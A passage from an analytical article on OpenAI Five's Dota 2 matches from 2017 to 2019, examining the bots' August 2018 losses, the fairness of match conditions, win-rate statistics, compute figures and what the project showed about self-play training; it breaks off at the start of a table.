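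OpenAI could check the forecasts much more thoroughly in self-play, where it had millions of games. Berner and colleagues write that their method trained such predictions "to a degree of calibration and accuracy," but they give no figures. Forecasts that were accurate in self-play might still be wrong against people. If the humans at the Benchmark were weaker than a copy of OpenAI Five, its real chances were higher than forecast in all three games.

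The rise to 17% in the third game is a small hint that this was so. If the forecasts were accurate, OpenAI Five would win 17% of the games in which its forecast got that high. Of the games that started with a forecast of 2.9%, no more than about one in six could then reach 17%, because otherwise OpenAI Five would win more than 2.9% of them. Such a rise is not very surprising, but it would be more likely if the humans were making mistakes that a copy of OpenAI Five would not have made.

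After the match, Fogged gave his team about a 5% chance if the bots drafted, down from the 20% he had suggested beforehand. When PC Gamer asked about The International later that month, he predicted that the bots would win. MoonMeander expected the professionals to struggle at first and perhaps lose a few games, then work out the bots' draft and strategies until their chances were close to even.

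## Why did OpenAI Five lose to top professionals in August 2018?

Within days of the Benchmark, professionals began to work out how OpenAI Five played. On 9 August it played a private best-of-three match against Team Secret, which Brockman described as the fourth-ranked team on the professional circuit. Berner and colleagues record that OpenAI Five won the first game when Team Secret conceded at 17:00, then lost the next two in 48:46 and 38:55. Brockman thought the win came while Team Secret was still adjusting to the bots' style of play.

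He disclosed the match in a tweet on 21 August, twelve days later and one day before OpenAI Five's first game at The International. He added that the bots had lost to several non-professional teams the previous week. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) quotes the tweet, even though the Team Secret match contradicts its headline.

The match helps explain the later losses because it used the same rules as the Benchmark. The teams drafted their own heroes, played an older version of Dota 2 and had several invulnerable couriers. OpenAI changed all three conditions before the games at The International in Vancouver.

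### The game against paiN Gaming

OpenAI went to Vancouver without knowing whom its bots would play, because that depended on which players were free. On 22 August the bots played paiN Gaming, one of the first two of the tournament's 18 teams to be eliminated. The Dota 2 Wiki lists the team's players as hFn, tavo, Kingrd and Duster from Brazil, and w33 from Romania.

At the start, three of the bots walked around in circles, according to The Register, and paiN got the first kill. About a third of the way through, the bots were winning fights and collecting more gold. paiN then caught up by taking towers, although the bots still had more kills. In the last fight, paiN killed all five bots and soon afterwards destroyed their Ancient, ending the game after 52 minutes and 29 seconds.

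Some of the bots' trouble came from Roshan, a monster that drops an item that revives a hero. The Verge's *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI* (2018) reports that the bots kept going after Roshan, which sometimes gave an important hero an extra life but at other times left their own territory undefended. They also wasted time lingering outside Roshan's lair.

Mike Cook, who researches AI in games, commented on the match live on Twitter, and gwern collected his remarks. Cook called the bots' small decisions "surgical", but he saw them make more strange choices as paiN put them under pressure. Gyrocopter used a disabling spell on a single small monster, and Death Prophet cast its most important spell with no enemies nearby. That spell takes a long time to recharge, so the bots risked having to fight without it. They also misused a Refresher Shard, an item that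 makes a hero's spells and items ready to use again. It appears only when Roshan dies for the third time, and Cook thought the bots had probably had little practice with it. By the 43rd minute paiN was ahead on gold and objectives.

### The game against the Chinese veterans

On 23 August OpenAI Five played a team of famous Chinese players, most of them past their peak. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) calls the team Big God. Three of the players were probably xiao8, BurNIng and Ferrari_430, because OpenAI wrote that three of its opponents had been on a team together, and Dot Esports' *Chinese legends xiao8, BurNIng, and Ferrari_430 join forces* reports that these three formed a team called Big God. The five players had earned an average of about $1 million each in tournaments, compared with $350,000 for paiN's players.

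The bots headed for the towers within two minutes and took an early lead of nine kills to four, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018). By the 23rd minute the teams were about level on kills and towers. The bots lost two towers while they were fighting Roshan.

While four of the human players kept the bots occupied, the fifth collected gold to build up his hero. According to *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018), the bots did not seem to notice, and by the end his hero was strong enough to help destroy them in fights. Cook said this was a natural way for people to play, but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

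The bots had a good chance to turn the game at around 40 minutes, which a viewer described in a Reddit discussion started by gwern. They had killed four of the humans, and all five of their own heroes were alive. Three bots attacked the barracks in the middle lane, while the other two, Axe and Lion, chased the last human, who was playing Lich, towards the top of the map. They killed him, which left the base undefended for about ten seconds, but only three bots were there to attack it. The humans then used buyback to return at once and fought the bots under a tower while Axe was still elsewhere. The viewer rated the bots' play here at the level of the bottom 40% of players. The bots lost after 45 minutes and 44 seconds.

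PC Gamer noticed that in both games the bots roughly kept up on kills but rarely on gold, which is usually a better sign of who is winning because it buys upgrades. OpenAI wrote that the bots had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, but it is unclear how it measured this. Brockman said in a tweet quoted by gwern that the network's win forecasts had become unreliable, probably because the team had stopped training them so it could concentrate on the bots' play.

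### Stronger opponents and no draft

The losses did not surprise OpenAI. Before the paiN game, Brockman told The Verge that staff had put the chance of winning below 50%. He gave the estimate as 30–40% in an interview with The Outline after the defeat, *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*. If he meant the chance of winning each game, the chance of losing both games was 36–49%. If he meant the chance of winning the best-of-three match, it was about 32–41%. Either way, two losses were quite likely even if nothing had gone wrong with the bots that week.

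Brockman's first explanation was that the professionals were extremely good. The Team Secret match supports this. OpenAI Five beat the Benchmark team in both games in which it drafted, then lost two out of three games to Team Secret four days later under the same rules. Four more days of training are unlikely to have made the bots much worse, so the opponents were probably the main difference. The Benchmark players were highly rated, but only one was a current professional and they were not a regular team.

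He also pointed out that the bots no longer chose their own heroes. The organisers and OpenAI had decided to skip the draft to save time. OpenAI said a third party provided the line-ups, but The Register reported that OpenAI's engineers and the human team agreed on them to keep the game balanced.

Playing without a draft took away a large advantage. At the Benchmark, OpenAI Five estimated its chances of winning at 95% and 76% after its own drafts, and Brockman noted that professionals were not familiar with which heroes did well in the bots' small pool. With balanced line-ups, the bots had to win by playing better. They might still have lost with a draft, as they did twice against Team Secret. The line-ups in Vancouver could also have favoured the humans by accident, and OpenAI had no easy way to check without reliable forecasts.

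### A new version and a single courier

On 17 August, five days before the paiN game, the team moved OpenAI Five from version 7.16 of Dota 2 to version 7.19, which had new items and abilities. The next day, it changed the courier rules and removed some inputs that it called "cheating" observations.

The bots had little time to adapt. Berner and colleagues give the number of training iterations at several dates, where each iteration is 32 updates to the network. If training went at a steady pace in late August, the bots that played paiN had trained for about 88,000 iterations. Only about 7% of these came after the change of version, and about 4% after the courier change.

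The new version of the game was probably the smaller problem. Berner and colleagues found that a trained network usually performed well enough on a new version to adapt smoothly. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions eight days after a similar update, although it was a much stronger player by then.

The courier change affected how the bots played. Until then, each hero had its own courier, which nobody could kill. When a hero lost health during an attack, its courier could bring a healing item so the hero could keep attacking. In ordinary Dota, the team shares one courier, which takes time to reach each hero and can die on the way. A badly hurt hero therefore usually has to retreat, and the attack may stop. OpenAI said the constant deliveries had led the bots to develop their high-pressure style.

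OpenAI expected the change to make the bots temporarily worse, but made it anyway because players wanted to see a more normal game. After the losses, OpenAI said it did not believe the change had caused them. It thought the bots needed more training and bug fixes, and that it should remove the remaining scripts.

The results against Team Secret are the best evidence for OpenAI's view, because the bots had the extra couriers and still lost twice. The bots were also competitive for much of both games in Vancouver. If the single courier had ruined their style, they should have struggled more early on, when they depended most on continuous attacks.

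However, Cook thought the bots were less aggressive against paiN than before, and a viewer in gwern's discussion of that game said paiN killed the courier a few times. The losses to non-professional teams may also be relevant, but Brockman did not say whether they came before or after 18 August.

The courier change may therefore have hurt the bots without being the main cause. They had beaten Team Secret in 17 minutes when they could keep attacking. With one courier, a strong team was probably more likely to survive the early attacks and reach the part of the game that the bots played badly. OpenAI did not report having the same professionals play the bots under both sets of rules, which would have tested this directly.

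### Changes at the last minute

The team was also changing how the network learned. The team already suspected that the bots were weaker than the best human players, so in the last few days it tried risky settings that might bring a sudden improvement.

One of these was the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the network. If the rate is too high, an update can damage skills the network already has, and if it is too low, a few days of training make almost no difference. Berner and colleagues graph the learning rate during those days in a section called "Bloopers". The team came to call such frantic adjustment "designing skyscrapers", presumably because the graph looked like a skyline. They concluded that people under time pressure choose such settings badly and that automated systems should do it.

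After the bots lost to paiN, OpenAI also reduced the rewards for things like kills and gold. Filip Wolski told The Register that the team hoped this would make the bots concentrate more on winning. The bots were more aggressive the next day, but they played different heroes against a different opponent, and one night was very little time for the new rewards to have much effect.

These changes may have made the bots slightly better or slightly worse. Berner and colleagues do not compare the network with one left on its earlier settings, so the graph is better evidence of how rushed OpenAI's team was than of why the bots lost. If OpenAI made the changes only in the final few days, they also came too late to explain the defeat by Team Secret.

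### Trouble in long games

The games in August have a clear pattern. These are their lengths in minutes, based on the list by Berner and colleagues:

| Opponent | Games OpenAI Five won | Games OpenAI Five lost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark team | 22, 25 | 36 |
| Team Secret | 17 | 49, 39 |
| paiN Gaming | None | 52 |
| Chinese veterans | None | 46 |

Every win took 25 minutes or less, and every loss took more than 35. The length of the games may not have caused the losses, because stronger opponents would make games longer even if the bots played equally well throughout. But the bots were level or ahead in the middle of both games in Vancouver and then made some very poor decisions, which suggests that their play got worse.

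Several people thought the bots could not plan far enough ahead. Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford quoted in *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence*, was impressed by how much complexity reinforcement learning could handle but thought long-term planning would need new systems. Brockman disagreed. He had said the half-life of rewards was now 14 minutes.

Brockman probably meant the horizon, the longer measure that Berner and colleagues use, which was also 14 minutes at the end of training. If so, the bots already looked as far ahead in August 2018 as they did when they beat the world champions in April 2019, and discounting future rewards cannot explain their losses in August. They may still have been bad at predicting which decisions would lead to those rewards.

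Commentators also suggested that the bots played for a narrow but likely win over a large but risky one, and so had not learned to take risks when they were behind. People had said the same of AlphaGo. The theory is less convincing for OpenAI Five, because its training rewarded gold, kills and towers as well as the final result, and a team that was far ahead would get more of these.

Some of the mistakes more likely came from lack of practice. The bots fought over creeps in every training game, but a Refresher Shard appears only if a game lasts long enough for Roshan to die three times. They may also have had little practice at deciding whether to chase one hero or attack an undefended base after 40 minutes, when everyone can afford buyback. A script still controlled the bots' own buybacks, so the network had never had to learn when to use them.

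Brockman warned against reading too much into strange behaviour. He told The Outline about a tester who had blamed the 1v1 bot's losses on its odd habits. A week later the bot was beating him, and it still had the habits. Brockman argued that training would have removed them if they had mattered. This argument is good for habits that appear in nearly every game but weaker for rare situations, because a mistake that seldom comes up in training has little effect on the rewards, even if it loses an important match.

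### More training, and the games against Team Lithium

OpenAI said the bots just needed more training. Brockman said their learning curves had not levelled off. gwern expected more training to fix some of the problems but wondered whether others would replace them.

The next professional opponent on the list was Team Lithium, which OpenAI Five beat three times in private on 5 October. Two of the games used the line-ups from The International and lasted 48:57 and 48:16. In the third, the teams drafted their heroes. Berner and colleagues give its length as 31:33, but they give the same length for two games against other teams, so this may be a copying error.

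The games were played on version 7.19 of Dota 2, and the list no longer mentions multiple couriers. OpenAI Five could therefore beat a professional team on the newer version, with one courier and line-ups it had not chosen. It could also win games of nearly 50 minutes. The system did not need a new learning algorithm to win under these conditions.

By October, the network had trained for about 50% more iterations than it had in August. The team had also doubled the size of the LSTM just after The International. In April 2019, OpenAI attributed the improvement since The International to using eight times as much computation, which it said came from training for longer, and did not mention the larger network. Nobody tested the smaller network against Team Lithium with the same amount of training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger network and how much from longer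 training.

The scripts do not seem to have been decisive. OpenAI had wanted to remove the last of them after Vancouver, but some were still in place when the bots beat the world champions.

The results against Team Lithium fit OpenAI's view that the bots lost in August mainly because they were not yet good enough, especially late in the game. They do not rule out that the courier change hurt the bots temporarily, since by October the bots had had seven weeks to get used to it. Team Lithium may also have been an easier opponent. Berner and colleagues count it as a professional team but give no ranking for it, and it did not play at The International.

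## Were the matches fair, and what do the win rates show?

OpenAI changed the rules several times between August 2017 and October 2018, so its programs did not win all their matches at the same game. These were the main conditions:

| Event | Format | Heroes allowed | Banned | Couriers | Who chose the heroes | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017, professionals | One against one | Shadow Fiend | Runes, neutral creatures, several items | Standard 1v1 rules | Nobody, as the format fixed them | 67 ms |
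| June 2018, test teams | Five against five | Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden, Lich | Wards, Roshan, invisibility, Scan, summons, illusions, six items | Five per team, invulnerable | Nobody, as both teams used the same five | 80 ms |
| 5 August 2018, Benchmark | Five against five | 18 | Scan, summons, illusions, Bottle, Divine Rapier | Five per team, invulnerable | The teams, but the audience chose the bots' heroes in game three | 200 ms |
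| 9 August 2018, Team Secret | Five against five | 18* | Same as the Benchmark* | Five per team, invulnerable* | The teams | 200 ms* |
| 22–23 August 2018, The International | Five against five | 18* | Summons, illusions, Bottle, Divine Rapier* | One per team, could die | A third party | 200 ms* |
| 5 October 2018, Team Lithium | Five against five | 18 or more* | Summons, illusions, Bottle, Divine Rapier* | One per team, could die* | Third-party line-ups in two games, the teams in one | 200 ms* |

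An asterisk marks an inference from the rules of earlier matches or from the dates when OpenAI Five gained new abilities. For example, Berner and colleagues report that it first used the Bottle on 12 October and the Divine Rapier on 28 November. Summons are extra units that a hero calls up, illusions are copies of a hero, and Scan checks a distant area for enemies.

### Exact data instead of a screen

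People play Dota 2 with a monitor, mouse and keyboard, while OpenAI's programs received numbers from the game and sent it commands directly. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on fairness in games between people and programs, reports that the technology site Motherboard called this "basically cheating". Motherboard pointed out that tournaments had disqualified people for using mice that could perform a series of actions automatically, and compared OpenAI Five to a whole team "with programmable mice and telepathy."

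Exact numbers give a program an advantage. Irpan noted in 2017 that people can see the health of every nearby unit but can't track it to the exact hit point. A program that does can calculate whether its next attack will kill a creep. The later OpenAI Five also received some ready-made calculations, including when an incoming projectile would land and how many creeps stood between two heroes. Good players estimate these things too, but it takes some of their attention.

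OpenAI gave two reasons for feeding its bots game data instead of images. In June 2018, it wrote that its method could in principle work from images, but that rendering them would take thousands of graphics processors. That explains the choice but doesn't make the matches any fairer. Berner and colleagues add that they wanted to study planning and high-level decisions, not vision.

Canaan and colleagues largely accept the second reason. They argue that if programs had to play from images, research on video games would have to wait until others had essentially solved computer vision. People also don't usually think of recognising pixel patterns as what makes a player an expert. Using images would not remove the program's advantage either, because it could still judge more accurately than a person whether an enemy was within range of a spell.

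This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't settle how much of OpenAI Five's success came from its strategy. OpenAI did not report any matches in which it gave the bots less exact numbers, so it is unknown how much the exact numbers helped. The bots had this advantage in their losses as well as their wins, so it does not explain why they beat the Benchmark team and then lost to Team Secret.

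### Seeing everything at once

A human player sees one part of the map in detail at a time, and has to move the view to see another part and click on an enemy to check its items. At every step, OpenAI Five received the details of everything its team could see. Brockman told The Register (2018) that getting the game in steps was "like playing with your eyes closed and opening them every four frames."

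OpenAI said the bots had no information that a human could not get. Berner and colleagues add that people could see a few small things that the bots could not. They acknowledge that the bots saw all their information at once, but do not believe this biased the comparison much. They report no experiment to test this.

In June, OpenAI argued that the differences between its programs and people mattered most in one-on-one play. This is plausible for the programs' fast reactions, but their ability to see everything at once probably matters more in the full game. Two players fighting in one lane can keep the whole fight on their screens. In a five-on-five game, a person watching the bottom lane may miss an enemy who briefly appears at the top.

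DeepMind faced the same objection with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Canaan and colleagues recount that AlphaStar beat two professionals in private while seeing the whole visible map at once. DeepMind then made it move a camera as people do, and it lost a live match to one of them. A single loss is weak evidence that the camera made the difference, but OpenAI did not report even a test this limited.

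### Reaction time

The 1v1 bot reacted in 67 milliseconds, or two frames. The June version of OpenAI Five took about 80 milliseconds on average, a figure Brockman explained in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The bot looked at every fourth frame, so it saw an event 1.5 frames late on average, with a range of zero to three, and it could respond on the next frame. The average total was 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each, or 82.5 milliseconds.

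OpenAI agreed that this was faster than a person, and by the Benchmark it had raised the figure to 200 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues report that in the later system, the game ran for another four frames while the network chose its action, instead of pausing as it had before. The bot therefore responded five to eight frames after an event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. This also saved computing time, because the game and the network could run simultaneously.

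For comparison, they give a typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds. The figure comes from a study of first-year medical students, because reliable figures for Dota professionals were hard to find. Professionals may be quicker than medical students in a simple test, but anyone is likely to be slower in a real game, where they have to notice what has happened and decide how to respond.

OpenAI said it had seen no change in how the bots played after it slowed them down, and credited their strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. Blitz said much the same after losing to them at the Benchmark. But Mike Cook, a researcher who commented on the games at The International, thought the bots still did things that seemed impossible for people. Canaan and colleagues cite his examples of bots interrupting an enemy's spell and combining their own powerful abilities.

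Cook's observation is compatible with a reaction time of 200 milliseconds. A person can react that fast only if they are looking at the right place and expecting something to happen, whereas the bots were always monitoring the game. All five also received nearly the same information at the same moment, so they could respond together without signaling to each other. This is probably what Motherboard meant by telepathy.

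Actions per minute were less of a problem. OpenAI Five averaged 150 to 170, although it could have made 450. Irpan had argued that extra actions help much less in Dota, where a player controls one hero, than in StarCraft, where a player controls an army.

### The "cheating" observations

OpenAI's assurance that the bots saw only what people could see has an unexplained exception. Berner and colleagues list the major changes they made to OpenAI Five during training. The entry for 18 August 2018 records the switch to a single courier and the removal of "cheating" observations.

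The paper does not explain what these observations were. According to the paper, Valve's interface hides areas in the fog of war, which kept the team from accidentally "cheating". The paper refers the reader to an appendix for an exception, but that appendix covers the learning rates before The International, a strange set of parameters and an item that disrupted training, not observations.

The explanation could be harmless. The quotation marks suggest that the team did not consider it serious cheating. Players cannot see the exact values of some of the final system's inputs, such as the time since an enemy last attacked, so a script estimated them from visible information. Earlier versions may have read the exact values. But the entry could also refer to something more useful, such as the position of a hidden enemy, and nothing in the paper rules this out.

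The bots that played the Benchmark and Team Secret probably had these observations, since both matches took place before 18 August. In June, OpenAI had said that the bots' data contained only information a human was allowed to access. Either that was slightly wrong at the time, or the problem arose later. The games at The International and against Team Lithium took place after the change, so the October wins did not depend on these observations.

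The removal came four days before the bots lost to paiN Gaming, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for that defeat, given their earlier losses to Team Secret. The results at The International are not enough to separate its effect from that of the courier change.

### A smaller game

Canaan and colleagues borrow a test from Peter Stone, who works on robot football. Under this test, a match between people and machines should preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots win, most people will agree they won at football rather than at something similar.

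The June version of Dota 2 failed this test for professional play, as OpenAI largely acknowledged. It wrote that the limit on heroes made the game very different from Dota at the highest level, though less different from ordinary public games, and it called wards and Roshan central to professional play. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* (2018) explains that the two are linked because a team needs to know when its opponents are attacking Roshan, and wards help it find out. The June version lacked both, so each team had much less to discover and to hide.

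The 18 heroes allowed at the Benchmark could form about 11 million pairings of teams, compared with about 19 quadrillion for all 115 heroes. Most of a professional's knowledge of the other heroes was therefore useless, as was their experience with illusions and summons.

The restrictions applied to both sides but affected them unequally. OpenAI Five had trained for thousands of years of game time on the restricted game, while its opponents had spent their careers on the full one. Canaan and colleagues list experience among the ways a contest can be unfair, but they also note that when two people compete, we treat more practice as part of a player's skill. The stronger complaint is therefore that the humans had practised a different game, not that they had practised less.

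OpenAI responded by removing restrictions. It added wards and Roshan within about a month of the June announcement, though many commentators had expected this to take another year. After switching to a single courier, OpenAI said it had removed the last major difference from what most professionals considered "Real Dota". PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) still described the restrictions on heroes and items as severe. The courier was probably the most visible difference during a game, but a pool of 18 heroes was still far from normal. The games at The International were more even in other ways, because the bots could not draft and, according to WIN.gg, a coin flip decided which side of the map each team got.

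Berner and colleagues later found that early training was about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. This suggests that OpenAI Five could have learned many more heroes with more time. But the test covered only early training, and nobody showed that a version with 80 heroes could beat professionals.

### What people said about the wins

After the 1v1 bot beat Dendi, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's backers, tweeted that OpenAI was the first to defeat the world's best players in competitive esports. He called the game "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go" (quoted in Morris, 2017, *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer*).

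Musk's comparison of Dota 2 with chess and Go is reasonable for the full game, at least by the number of possible situations and actions. But the bot had played only the one-on-one game, with one hero, Shadow Fiend. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* called Musk's claim true only "to a point", and added that Shadow Fiend depends on accurate timing and placement, which programs are naturally good at. The 1v1 game does have hidden information and happens in real time, which makes it a different kind of problem from chess and Go, but not obviously a harder one.

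Bill Gates praised OpenAI Five in June 2018 because the bots had worked as a team, according to Business Insider India's *Bill Gates hails 'huge milestone' for AI* (2018). The bots could then play only five heroes and had not faced a professional team. The headline also said that they "destroy humans", which was too strong. Gates's point about teamwork is more defensible, because the five heroes still had to act together under the restrictions.

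Rock Paper Shotgun's *Clickuorice Allsorts* summed up Cook's view as "They're good, but not that good". Cook was mostly positive about the project but warned that bots can seem better at the whole game than they are when they are very good at one thing, such as group fights.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine that was essentially human, but they do not think this makes such matches worthless. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) cites their argument and still calls wins over skilled players very impressive. "Basically cheating" therefore seems too harsh, especially since OpenAI disclosed most of the advantages itself. But the unexplained observations are a reason to be more cautious about the matches before 18 August.

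### What a perfect score can show

A very short match gives little evidence of a program's strength, even if the match is fair. If the 1v1 bot had a fixed probability p of winning each game against a given player, and the result of one game did not affect the next, its chance of winning n games in a row would be pⁿ.

The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p for which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time. (The interval allows another 2.5% for errors in the other direction.) Solving pⁿ = 0.025 gives p = 0.025^(1/n):

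| Opponent | Score | Lower bound on the bot's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arteezy | 10–0 | 69% |
| SumaiL | 6–0 | 54% |
| Dendi | 2–0 | 16% |

On these assumptions, the bot was very probably better than Arteezy and SumaiL at this kind of game. The bot's 2–0 win over Dendi, the only one of the three results from the main stage, is compatible with a bot that would lose five out of six games to him. If the two were equally good, the bot would win 2–0 a quarter of the time.

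But neither assumption holds. OpenAI kept changing the bot, so its skill was not fixed. Arteezy lost three games to a version that combined two bots, so he presumably lost the other seven to the newer bot. Taken separately, the three games give a lower bound of 29% on the bot's win rate against him, and the seven give 59%. The professionals who kept practising against the bot also got better at beating it.

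The games were not independent either. A player who has not yet found a way to beat the bot may lose every game for the same reason. Suppose half of all professionals spot a weakness immediately and the other half do not. The bot wins 40% of its games against the first group and all of them against the second, so its overall win rate is 70%. If it plays ten games against one randomly chosen professional, it has about a 50% chance of winning them all. If the games were independent and the bot had a 70% chance of winning each one, that chance would be less than 3%. A run of ten wins against one person can be much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

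The bounds also apply only to the player in question, because the bot had no single win rate against people. SumaiL won two of three games against the bot of 9 August, the day Arteezy lost all ten of his. Visitors at the open event played differently and found other ways to win.

### The games of 2018

Berner and colleagues list 15 games that OpenAI Five played in 2018:

| Opponents | Won by OpenAI Five | Lost by OpenAI Five |
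|---|---|---|
| Internal and audience teams, 6 June | 4 | 0 |
| Benchmark team, 5 August | 2 | 1 |
| Team Secret, 9 August | 1 | 2 |
| paiN Gaming and the Chinese veterans, 22–23 August | 0 | 2 |
| Team Lithium, 5 October | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

OpenAI Five won 67% of these games, with a 95% interval of 38% to 88%, calculated as before. The percentage means little, because it depends on whom OpenAI played. More games against staff would have raised it, and more against Team Secret would probably have lowered it. The games also differed greatly, as OpenAI's published forecasts for the Benchmark showed.

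The list is also incomplete. Berner and colleagues describe it as the major matches against highly skilled people, but they leave out three teams OpenAI reported on in June: Valve's staff, the amateur team and the semi-professional team. Adding the four wins and two losses that OpenAI reported against the amateurs and semi-professionals gives 14 wins and 7 losses, so the win rate is still 67%.

The omission matters more when judging who could beat the bots. The amateur and semi-professional teams each beat them at least once, but the published list shows only one loss to a team below the top professional level, in the game for which the audience deliberately gave the bots bad heroes. The list also leaves out the staff team's win in May and the losses to non-professional teams that Brockman mentioned in August.

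OpenAI Five won one game and lost four against Team Secret and the two teams at The International. The 95% interval for its win rate is about 1% to 72%. If the sides had been equally good, the bots would still have won at most one of the five games about 19% of the time. The score alone is therefore not enough to show that these teams were better, although the bots' poor decisions late in the games make that likely.

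The three October wins against Team Lithium bring the bots' record against these four teams to 4–4. If the bots had not improved since August and all four teams were equally strong, the chance that the four wins would include all three October games is 7%. That is modest evidence that something had changed, but it doesn't show whether the bots had improved or Team Lithium was an easier opponent.

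Estimating a win rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 independent games. OpenAI never played that many against one professional team with one version of its bots. In April 2019, the bots won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, but those games did not measure how often the bots would beat a team like Team Secret.

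## What did the project show about self-play?

In June 2018, when OpenAI Five had beaten amateurs but no top professionals, OpenAI concluded from these results that reinforcement learning could produce long-term planning at "large but achievable scale" and without fundamental advances. In a post, it said this was "contrary to our own expectations" and added that the program also needed a reasonable way of exploring the game.

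OpenAI trained the bots with existing methods, PPO from 2017 and the LSTM from the 1990s. In April 2019, OpenAI wrote that scale was the fundamental improvement it had needed, and that achieving and using that scale had taken up most of its research effort.

There was little evidence for OpenAI's claim in June 2018, and the bots' losses that August made it look doubtful. But the team then kept training the bots with the same algorithm, so the next eight months were a fair test of the claim. If the bots had stopped improving before they reached the level of the best teams, OpenAI would have been wrong.

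### How much computing it took

OpenAI published these estimates:

| Version | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| 1v1 bot, 2017 | 8 |
| OpenAI Five, 6 June 2018 | 11 |
| OpenAI Five, 5 August 2018 | 35 |
| OpenAI Five, 13 April 2019 | 770 (give or take 50) |

The April version had used 22 times as much computation as the one that played the Benchmark. OpenAI also said it had used eight times as much as the version at The International, which implies that the International version had used nearly three times as much as the Benchmark version. Either training sped up sharply in the two and a half weeks after the Benchmark, or the two estimates measure different things.

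All of these figures are lower than what the project consumed. Berner and colleagues explain that the 770 covers only the graphics processors that adjusted the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Another 30% went on the graphics processors that chose the bots' actions in practice games, 30% on the processors that ran those games, and 10% on everything else. The training run therefore cost more than three times as much as the part covered by the 770.

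The estimate also omits small experiments, false starts and any training the team threw away before the final run began. Surgery made this last category rather arbitrary, because if the team had started again from scratch after five months, the published total would have been lower for the same amount of computation. Berner and colleagues recommend taking the number with "a large grain of salt".

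### The match against OG

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match against OG, the team that had won The International the previous August. Both sides drafted from a pool of 17 heroes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose an unorthodox line-up for the first game because it thought the bots were weak against early ambushes and randomness. One of its players took Riki, a hero that can turn invisible.

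According to Berner and colleagues, the bots' drafting program raised its forecast of a win from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. About five minutes into the game, OG quickly killed three of the bots and the forecast fell. At about 18 minutes, the bots killed three of OG's heroes, gathered in the middle lane and estimated a 95% chance of winning. They won in 38:18 and took the second game in 20:51.

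Two games are not much evidence, and OG was no longer the strongest team in the world; GosuGamers ranked it about 11th. But these were the last of 12 straight wins by OpenAI Five against professional teams. It had already beaten Team Lithium three times in October 2018, SG Esports four times in January and Alliance three times in February. For 12 wins out of 12, the formula used earlier gives a lower bound of 74% on its win rate, subject to the same doubts.

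OpenAI reported that the April version of its bots beat the version from The International in 99.9% of games. It warned that the comparison was biased because the games used the April version of Dota 2, on which the older bots had never trained.

The results support the June 2018 claim, because a system that still used PPO went from losing to top professionals to beating them. Like the wins over Team Lithium, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from longer training.

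### Training it again

The team changed the game, the network and the settings while OpenAI Five trained, so its success might have depended on a lucky sequence of changes. To check, they trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random parameters, using the final version of all three from the start.

Rerun began on 18 May 2019. Berner and colleagues give its end date as both 12 June and 12 July, but July fits their statement that it took two months. Rerun's TrueSkill rating reached 210 after 13 days, 232 after 20, 245 after 33 and 258 after 42, compared with 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. When the team stopped training it, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving. It had used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth as much as the original OpenAI Five.

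This is the best evidence that the method worked reliably. It also suggests that most of the original computation was used to find out what to train rather than to train it. A team starting in 2017 could not have avoided that four-fifths of the computation, because the final settings came from what was learned in the first run.

Rerun also showed a drawback of surgery, since the original agent had levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach. Berner and colleagues still thought surgery was worthwhile while the game kept changing. They calculated that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they admitted they would probably have made fewer changes in that case.

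Rerun's agent got worse as its heroes began to use the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. The team banned the item from purchase and the agent went on improving. In the original run, the bots had learned to use the Rapier without trouble. The team suspected that this was because it had been introduced late, when the heroes already shared all their rewards and it made no difference to them which teammate held it. If so, the order in which an agent meets parts of a game can matter as well as the amount of practice.

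### Did the bots plan ahead?

OpenAI's claim was about long-term planning, which winning does not prove. Berner and colleagues tested it by further training copies of an agent that had a horizon of three minutes (a half-life of about two minutes), giving the copies different horizons. Copies with longer horizons won more games against the original agent. The benefit shrank but continued up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes.

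PPO could learn from rewards that were several minutes away, which many researchers had doubted. The longest horizons may not have been necessary, though. OpenAI Five finished training with a 14-minute horizon, but Rerun beat it with a six-minute horizon.

The team also looked for plans inside the network. They trained small additional networks to predict, from the LSTM's state, whether a particular hero would soon help destroy a particular building. This training could not alter the main network, so the predictions had to rely on information already in the LSTM's state. In the first game against OG, two of the bots' heroes attacked a tower, and the predicted probability that they would destroy it rose. When OG's heroes chased them away, it dropped to zero. In other cases, the predictions were high for heroes who later joined an attack and low for those busy elsewhere.

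This suggests that the LSTM's state contained something like an intention for the next minute or two. But a person watching the game could often make the same predictions from the heroes' positions, so the state may have contained only a good description of the situation. Neither test covers strategies that last a whole game, which critics in August 2018 thought the bots lacked.

### Smaller experiments

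Berner and colleagues also varied one part of the training system at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
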